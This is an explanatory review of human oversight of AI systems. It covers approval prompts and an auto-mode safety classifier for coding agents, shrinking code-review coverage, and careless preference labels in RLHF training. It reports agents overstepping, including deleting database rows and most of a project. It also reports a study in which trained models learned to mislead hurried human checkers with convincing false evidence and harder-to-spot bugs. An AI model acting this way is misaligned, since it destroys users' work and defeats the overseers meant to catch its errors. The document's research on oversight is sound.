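Teachers left a larger error in the harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%, and rose to 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50 points). The AI label had no clear effect on how teachers corrected lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis indicated that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

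The exercise came with a list showing which answers were right and wrong, so the teachers didn't have to find the student's mistakes. The experiment therefore tests whether people are willing to overrule a mark, not whether they read less carefully when they think an AI has done the work.

The reason for the label's effect is also unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI's mark because a harsh AI seemed more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. According to Monash University's statement, younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge the AI, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution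 because some of the differences between groups were uncertain.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) measured inspection more directly by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

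Participants generally looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds (60% longer) on a more complex passage of 25 lines. Times differed little for very short passages. Participants' eyes jumped about the same distance between fixations, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. But participants who made equally short jumps for longer may have reread the code, so the label could also have made them more thorough.

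The belief that an AI wrote the code may not explain all of the extra time. The labels also included a highlighted background and the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used this instruction in their review, some as a description of what the code should do and others to help them understand the code. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have had less effect.

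The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the extra time doesn't show that the labels helped. Twelve participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to focus on style and consistency because they expected its logic to be sound, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI could therefore spend longer on labelled code and still miss a logic error that she would have caught in a colleague's work.

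## Approving agents' actions and reviewing their code

A developer who uses a programming agent can catch its mistakes when it asks for permission to act and when she or a colleague reviews its code. Harmful requests are rare and the agent is usually right, and both conditions make people more likely to miss errors when approving actions. A developer may also have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day.

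### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested how well people handle these prompts in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

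Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic also tested the commands on auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which an AI classifier decides whether an action can go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The table is derived from these totals and Anthropic's counts of how often the testers and the classifier disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
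|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

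Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline accounts for few of their misses. If they had all blocked at the early rate, about 179 of them would have stopped the command, 36 more than did, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Shorter sessions alone therefore could not have solved the problem.

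The late rate is close to 3%, which is the share someone would stop by refusing requests at random as often as Claude Code users refuse them. The early rate of 17% is well above that, so some testers were evidently reading the requests. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from ordinary users, not the testers.

Repetition may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised when the command appeared. If the command appeared halfway through every session, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include those who clicked fastest, and fast clickers probably block less at any point.

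### How far the result carries over

The testers had little reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. A destructive command could not have damaged anything they valued, so the loss L in the cost-benefit formula for checking was close to zero. Some testers may have understood the command and approved it because they thought it could do no harm in a test environment. Developers working with their own files would probably block more destructive commands.

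Other features of the experiment may have made the testers perform better than ordinary users would. They knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, while many harmful commands look more ordinary. The 13.6% is therefore strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers without noticing or caring, but not a reliable estimate of how often developers do so in their own work.

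The comparison with the classifier needs more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. The study has not been peer reviewed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment.

An earlier post by Anthropic partly fills this gap with a test of the classifier on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code had attempted for the company's employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

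The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs on the side of blocking. It missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, which removed most of the false alarms but let more of the harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

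Even so, developers in ordinary work would have to block about six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier's catch rate of 83%. The experiment supports using a classifier instead of inattentive clicking. It doesn't compare the classifier with a person who reads every command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

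Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented on the results a day after they appeared. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting deliberate attacks. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the approval experiment.

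Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode led to serious harm in 6 out of 10,000 sessions, but the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode ones. The share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe.

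### Plans, prompts and standing permissions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, but 3% of permission prompts for individual commands. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's figures, goes further and concludes that people are very good at judging an agent's overall direction.

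The rejection rates don't support that stronger conclusion. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of a new requirement. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to run tests. To find out whether people are good at judging plans, researchers would have to plant errors in them and count how many people notice.

The difference fits the cost-benefit account of checking. One plan can determine the next hour of work, so a minute spent reading it may save a lot of time. A single command usually matters much less, and refusing it interrupts work that is probably going well.

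Many users avoid the prompts by giving standing permissions, which let the agent take certain actions without asking again. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and manage files. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that runs a general programming tool such as Python. The second kind of rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or change settings. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

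A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These settings lower the inspection rate however attentive users are. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands she sees will catch about 10% overall. Standing rules would reduce the figure further. However, some people may skip permission checks mainly in isolated environments where the agent can do little damage, which would make the loss of protection smaller.

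A narrow standing permission can be sensible. If a developer lets the agent run a code formatter without asking, she has fewer harmless requests to review, and harmful requests make up a larger share of the rest. She might even catch more of the harmful ones, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. A broad permission, however, also lets the agent take harmful actions without asking.

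A permission given for one purpose can also stay in effect after that purpose is served. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the programming tool Cursor who turned off its file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Prompts that don't reveal what a command will do

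Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's request from the approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't include enough detail for the user to make an informed decision. Some cases involved both.

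Approval prompts usually show the command but not its effects. One request in the collection was a long line of code that checked for a file, replaced some text in it and searched for the result. Working out what it would change takes knowledge and patience. A short command can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever setup.py contains, so the user would have to open that file to know what she was approving.

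In such cases, a user can read every word of the prompt and still miss the danger because the evidence is somewhere else. Her detection rate is low despite an inspection rate of 100%. Reading the prompt more closely won't help, although a cautious user could refuse everything she doesn't understand.

Public reports can't show how common these failures are, because people rarely post when an agent deletes nothing, and dramatic losses are more likely to attract attention than small ones. They also can't show how many users would have approved the same command after reading a clearer prompt.

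### Comparison with browser warnings

Web browsers posed a similar problem long before AI agents did. A browser may warn that a site contains malicious software or that the site's identity can't be confirmed, and the user can usually ignore the warning and continue. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored between 7% and 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, depending on the browser and the type of threat. They ignored 33% of warnings about a site's identity certificate in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

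People therefore don't click through every warning. Some of the difference in how often they click through could arise because warnings about malicious software are more likely to be right than certificate warnings, which often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. The design of the warnings matters too, as the gap between the two browsers suggests. Approval prompts give people even less reason for alarm than certificate warnings, because agents use them for routine work.

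People also respond less to warnings they see repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how people reacted to the same warnings over five working days. Attention fell with repeated viewing and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. In both experiments, the decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

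An earlier brain-scan study by the same research group, published in 2015, found a large drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning. If approval prompts have a similar effect, Anthropic's testers could have become habituated within the first few minutes. Those who had used programming agents before may have been habituated before they started. Either would help explain why the testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but so would the low stakes.

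The browser research also suggests the late rate of 5% may not be permanent. A developer who has stopped reading prompts by the afternoon may pay more attention the next morning. Anthropic's experiment couldn't test this because it measured each person's response only once.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Code review lets people catch problems they missed when approving agents' actions, but reviewers have to keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

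By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the workload:

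| | Before the growth | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total, but it covered a smaller share of the code. The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and handle the extra pull requests by approving them more quickly.

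Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review as the others. The fall in coverage therefore seems to reflect a change in how the company handled code in general. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

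AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The extra time includes waiting, so people didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading. Some extra reading is plausible, because people in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment looked longer at code with an AI label. But AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

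Pull requests that received detailed human review remained slow to complete. Before the growth, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved mainly because fewer changes received this kind of review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After completing an AI-labelled pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week (up 5.3 percentage points), but they were also more likely to open a new feature (up 4.8 points). Because the two increases were almost the same, the extra fixes probably reflect busier developers more than worse code.

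These measures would miss some kinds of harm, such as bugs that stay hidden for months or that another developer fixes, and code that works well but is hard to change later. The data therefore can't show whether the AI reviewers made up for the loss of human review. The company also had generous budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so results may differ at other firms.

The commentary on Anthropic's figures cites another 2026 study, *Habituation at the Gate*, which covers more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. According to the commentary, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as people gained experience with the agents, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. This could be habituation, but the same pattern would appear if the agents improved or if reviewers learned which changes needed little attention.

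### Review rates in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code review in the first quarter of 2024, before programming agents were common, with code review from October 2025 to June 2026. It covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

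They separated pull requests with detectable AI use from the rest. They also set aside 42 accounts that had each completed at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters they studied. The table shows the results for June 2026.

| Type of pull request | Number completed | Reviewed, counting every pull request equally | Reviewed, weighting projects by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% |
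| Detected AI use | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| From a very high-volume account | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The gap between AI and other pull requests disappears when each project is weighted by its number of regular contributors. To see how this can happen, suppose a project with ten contributors reviews 90 of its 100 AI-written changes, while a project with one contributor reviews 150 of 300. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting the projects by contributors gives 86%, because the larger team's project counts ten times as much.

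The first figure measures how much of the code was reviewed, and the second is closer to what happens in a typical contributor's project. Comparing them suggests that the gap comes mainly from projects where few people produce many AI-written changes. There is little sign that teams generally review AI-written code less often than other code.

Bodkin and colleagues selected the high-volume accounts they call "fleet operators" by volume alone. They didn't examine what the accounts submitted or whether they used AI, so a "fleet operator" may not be directing many agents. In early 2024, other people already reviewed only about half of these accounts' pull requests. By June 2026 the share had fallen to about 20%, although it was 44% in projects that were active throughout the study. Much of the fall therefore comes from projects that joined the data later or were active only some of the time.

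These accounts still have a large effect on the overall review rate. Their share of completed pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups, the review rate fell from about 76% in January 2024 to 68% in June 2026, even though the rate for pull requests without detected AI use rose slightly. A team's own review rate could therefore stay the same while a growing share of all new code went unreviewed.

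Comments declined more clearly than reviews. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per 1,000 lines on changes without detected AI use. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on such changes and 1.4 on changes with detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a possible sign of declining attention.

Part of the decline in comments per line comes from longer changes. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each, but they averaged about 770 lines. Reviewers may write roughly one comment per change regardless of its length. Some of the extra lines may also need little review, since the counts include automatically generated files.

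The comparison between AI-written and other code is imprecise in any case, because some of the changes in the "no detected AI use" group were probably AI-written too. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use from traces such as a tool's signature, which many tools don't leave and developers can remove. By the second quarter of 2026, they had found such traces in 17% of pull requests, but the true share of AI use must be higher.

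### Reading that leaves no record

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in a different set of open-source projects. Among completed pull requests, 79.0% of those a person had written with an AI agent received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI. The gap was widest for people with no existing code in the project. Newcomers who worked without AI received more feedback than the contributors with the most code in the project, while newcomers who used AI received less.

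The projects may have given people and agents different kinds of work. Gao and colleagues suggest that many of the AI-assisted changes involved easy tasks, but they didn't test this. They also counted every pull request equally, so a few projects with many pull requests could account for much of the gap, as a few seem to in Bodkin and colleagues' data.

How Gao and colleagues counted reviews may matter even more. When an agent opened a pull request from its own account, a comment from the person who had assigned the task counted as outside feedback, and only 1.3% of these pull requests got no human response. If the same person had instead checked the agent's code privately and opened the pull request under her own name, her review would not have been recorded. For some of the 79%, then, someone may have read the code carefully before opening the pull request.

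Review records can also overstate how thoroughly people checked the code. A formal review may consist of one click, and a reviewer who comments on the first file may never open the last. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people commenting on AI-written pull requests were often directing the agent instead of independently reviewing its work. A high review rate could include many such instructions.

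Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written changes to review. Respondents said they didn't reject such changes automatically. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and test results, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards. These are stated intentions, and people may act differently under pressure. But they suggest that some changes remain unreviewed because reviewers want a better explanation, while others were added to the program without anyone else checking them.

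A team can review fewer changes and still catch as many bugs if it picks the changes most likely to contain them. Suppose a team reviews a random 89% of its changes and notices half of the bugs in them, or 44.5% of all bugs. If it reviews only 68% of changes, but those contain 90% of the bugs, it catches 45% at the same detection rate. If they contain only 68% of the bugs, it catches 34%. The figures from He and colleagues could fit either case, because the researchers didn't know which changes contained bugs.

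## What careless ratings do to the models trained on them

A careless preference label can do wider harm than an unread code change in one program, because the label becomes training data and can affect every answer the trained model later gives. The amount of harm depends on what the rater did instead of reading.

### What coin flips do to the scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts a gap in reward scores into a probability of preference, and training reverses this calculation. If a share q of the labels favours answer A over answer B, the gap that fits them is

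r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, add inattention to this model. They assume that a rater gives a share η of her labels with care and flips a coin for the rest. If a share p of careful raters would choose A, the share of all labels that favour A is

q = ½ + η(p − ½)

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer response A to response B, and 30% of all labels are careless and therefore random. Then 71% of all labels favour A, and the reward gap between the two responses shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, or by about 35%. A still gets the higher score, as it would with any share of random labels below 100%.

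A smaller gap means training changes the language model less. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model drifts too far from its starting version. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the ideal trained model would give A 80% of the time with careful labels and 71% with the careless ones mixed in. The developer could make up for this by reducing the penalty, but that would enlarge all the gaps by the same factor, and coin flips shrink some gaps more than others.

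| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels for A with 30% coin flips | Gap without coin flips | Gap with coin flips | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 63% |

Careless ratings shrink the score gap between two answers most when careful raters agree most. If 99% of careful raters would reject a dangerous answer and 80% would reject a clumsy one, the score gap for the dangerous answer should be more than three times the gap for the clumsy one. With the coin-flip ratings included, it is less than twice as large.

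This calculation assumes that raters are equally careless about every pair. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that label errors are more likely on some pairs than others, because raters are unlikely to disagree about an answer that plainly ignores the instructions but may differ over how best to comfort someone. If raters also pay more attention to obvious faults, the largest gaps would shrink less than in the table.

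### Why a shared shortcut is worse

Suppose 30% of raters are careless and always pick the longer of two answers, as raters who favour length might, while 70% of the careful raters prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the labels, so the reward model scores the longer one higher.

If careless raters all take the same shortcut and pick the longer answer, they reverse the ranking of the two answers once their share of all raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share of careful raters who prefer the shorter answer. That threshold is 17% if p is 60%, 29% if p is 70% and 44% if p is 90%, so the ranking is easiest to reverse when careful raters are closely divided.

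Collecting more labels makes this mistake more certain. The table shows how often most labels would favour the shorter answer, both with this mistake and with coin flips.

| Labels collected | Careless raters flip coins | Careless raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 49% |
| 25 | 93% | 46% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 2% |

No developer would collect 10,000 labels for one pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, which has much the same effect.

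The shortcut also distorts the scores when the better answer is the longer one, because that answer then gets 79% of the labels instead of 70%. Suppose a simple reward model gives one bonus for being better and another for being longer. The two bonuses must add up to 1.32 to fit pairs where the better answer is longer, and the quality bonus minus the length bonus must equal −0.04 to fit pairs where it is shorter. Being better is then worth 0.64 points and being longer 0.68. A language model trained on these scores could get the length bonus on every question by writing more, even if the extra text added nothing useful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this stage of training amplifies a reward model's errors.

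### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the trained model. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used them to create preference labels, and made a chosen share of the labels wrong. They then trained a smaller language model, T5-Large, directly on the labels to summarise Reddit posts and reply in conversations. They measured the model's win rate, which was how often the large reward model preferred its answers to those it gave before this training.

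The researchers counted wrong labels rather than careless ones. A coin flip is right half the time, so if 30% of labels are coin flips, about 15% are wrong. Below 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% wrong labels, which is equivalent to flipping a coin for 90% of them. When every label was a coin flip, training made the model worse.

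Random carelessness therefore seems to do limited harm until it becomes very common. But the experiment used simulated raters and a small model by today's standards, and the reward model that defined the correct labels also scored the results.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: random flips, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and labels from an inaccurate copy of the large reward model. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate. None of them consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't show that raters who all relied on the same shortcut would do as little harm. Gao and colleagues also left out a simulated rater from robotics research who judges only the last part of what she sees, because people don't usually judge texts that way. The studies of how people read AI answers suggest that a rater who judges mainly by the opening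 would be more realistic.

Discarding pairs whose two responses got similar scores from the large reward model helped against two of the three kinds of error, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common in clear-cut pairs. Real developers would also have to estimate which pairs are close, since they don't have the true scores.

Some training, for instance on mathematics problems, uses an answer key instead of human preferences. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurably worse performance when 20% to 30% of the answers in the key were wrong, and no threshold below which errors were harmless. When 50% were wrong, improved training methods still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the standard method with a clean key.

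### Why an accuracy test can miss the damage

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it scores the preferred answer higher. Random ratings shrink the score gaps between preferred and rejected answers without reversing them, so moderate carelessness should barely affect the result. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this pattern in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference labels, with up to half the labels swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels, equivalent to choosing 20% of them at random, lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. One model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. The average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were swapped.

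When half the labels were swapped, they contained no information about quality, yet the reward model still ranked answers by length. Reward models trained on random labels may therefore have a length bias that the raters don't have.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations. Careless labels may therefore do the most damage where the better answer is hardest to recognise, which is also where raters have the most reason to take shortcuts.

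A language model can learn less well even when its accuracy score stays steady. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding wrong labels lowered the trained models' win rates but barely changed how accurately they identified preferred answers. In one version, accuracy rose slightly.

The share of wrong labels in real datasets is uncertain. Gao and colleagues cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. Random guesses are wrong half the time, so guessing could explain all the errors in HH-RLHF only if raters guessed on about 78% of the pairs. Much of the 39% more likely comes from real differences in preference, difficult comparisons or mistakes in the estimate.

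Random labeling doesn't explain every bad dataset either. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines two sets of human labels for a simulated robot hand. The labels contradicted the programmed reward in 55% and 60% of pairs, while random labels would contradict it in 50% on average. The raters may have judged something other than what the program rewarded, such as how natural the movement looked.

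### Estimating how careful a rater is

A developer could discard careless raters' labels if it knew who they were. It is hard to identify them by having an expert label some of the same pairs and checking how often each rater agrees, because even a careful rater will often disagree with the expert when both answers are reasonable.

Suppose that in each pair, 70% of careful people, including experts, would choose A. A fully careful rater would agree with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs would agree 56.4% of the time. It would take about 10,000 expert labels to tell these raters apart with 95% confidence, whichever of the two is being tested.

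Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal auditor, who knew how strongly people prefer each answer, would need 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of their four datasets. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that had experts check that many might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

They propose showing the rater some pairs twice and counting how often she gives the same label. This allows for differences in taste, because the rater only has to agree with herself. If a careful rater contradicts herself on 5% of repeated pairs, a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of them would contradict herself on 14%. About 110 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two raters apart with the same confidence as before.

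Repeating pairs works well for detecting random choices but not a consistent shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and remember what they chose.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to measure how attentive chatbot users are when they choose between two answers, as they are sometimes asked to do. A company can't easily ask users to repeat a choice, so it would instead show them one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, a user who chooses it 62% of the time is halfway between full attention and choosing at random. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and then rates each person.

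The tests of the method used simulated users, typically 400 making 50 choices each. Keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version in all four main comparisons, by one to six percentage points. In one comparison, it rose from 63% to 67%. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because every user then chooses each side about half the time.

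The simulated users were either attentive or random, as the method assumes. A real user with unusual tastes might prefer the weaker model and look careless. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always chooses the longer one would look unusually attentive.

### Paying for consistency

A company that knows how careful its raters are can also pay them for being careful. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. Under a bonus contract, a rater gets a fixed extra payment if she labels enough of the repeated pairs consistently. Under a linear contract, her pay rises with each consistent pair.

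Neither contract works as well as one based on direct knowledge of the rater's care, because luck affects her audit result. With n repeated pairs, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay. Going from 100 repeated pairs to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay. A bonus mainly motivates raters near the threshold, since someone well above it gains little from being more careful.

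These results depend on the assumptions that raters weigh pay against effort, that they dislike uncertain pay, and that consistency is a sign of care. The contract may undermine the last assumption, because raters can earn the full payment with almost no work by always picking the longer answer. Paying for consistency could therefore lead careless raters to replace harmless random choices with the same shortcut.

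### Training a model against hurried checkers

Imperfect judgements can describe people's preferences badly, and training on them might also produce answers whose errors are harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

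The researchers used two reward models for the story task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward imitated a quick human check, because people in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding whether a program worked.

They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

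| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs they caught fell from about 70% to 52%.

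The fall happened even though the checkers put in as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the errors had become harder to find. Incorrect programs now often passed the checkers' own tests, and they were more complicated and harder to read. The arguments about stories contained fewer contradictions, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its errors misled people far less often.

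The experiment doesn't directly compare careful with careless labels. The hurried checkers only judged the finished models, and the people whose judgements trained the first story reward model had no time limit. The programming task comes closest to testing the effect of training on quick checks, but only ten people judged it.

### The dispute over missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the program for the story task cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Because the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model had no story to check its answers against, sounding convincing was nearly the only way to earn more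 reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes. They used the newer Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, gave both models the full story, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They found no sign of reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

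They blame the missing text for all the reward hacking in the original experiment, but their results don't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet reward hacking didn't return. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made some difference.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies still have to shorten their training texts. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source. Withholding it is a reasonable way to imitate a rater who judges an argument without opening the source. But raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, because it wouldn't affect what that model can read.

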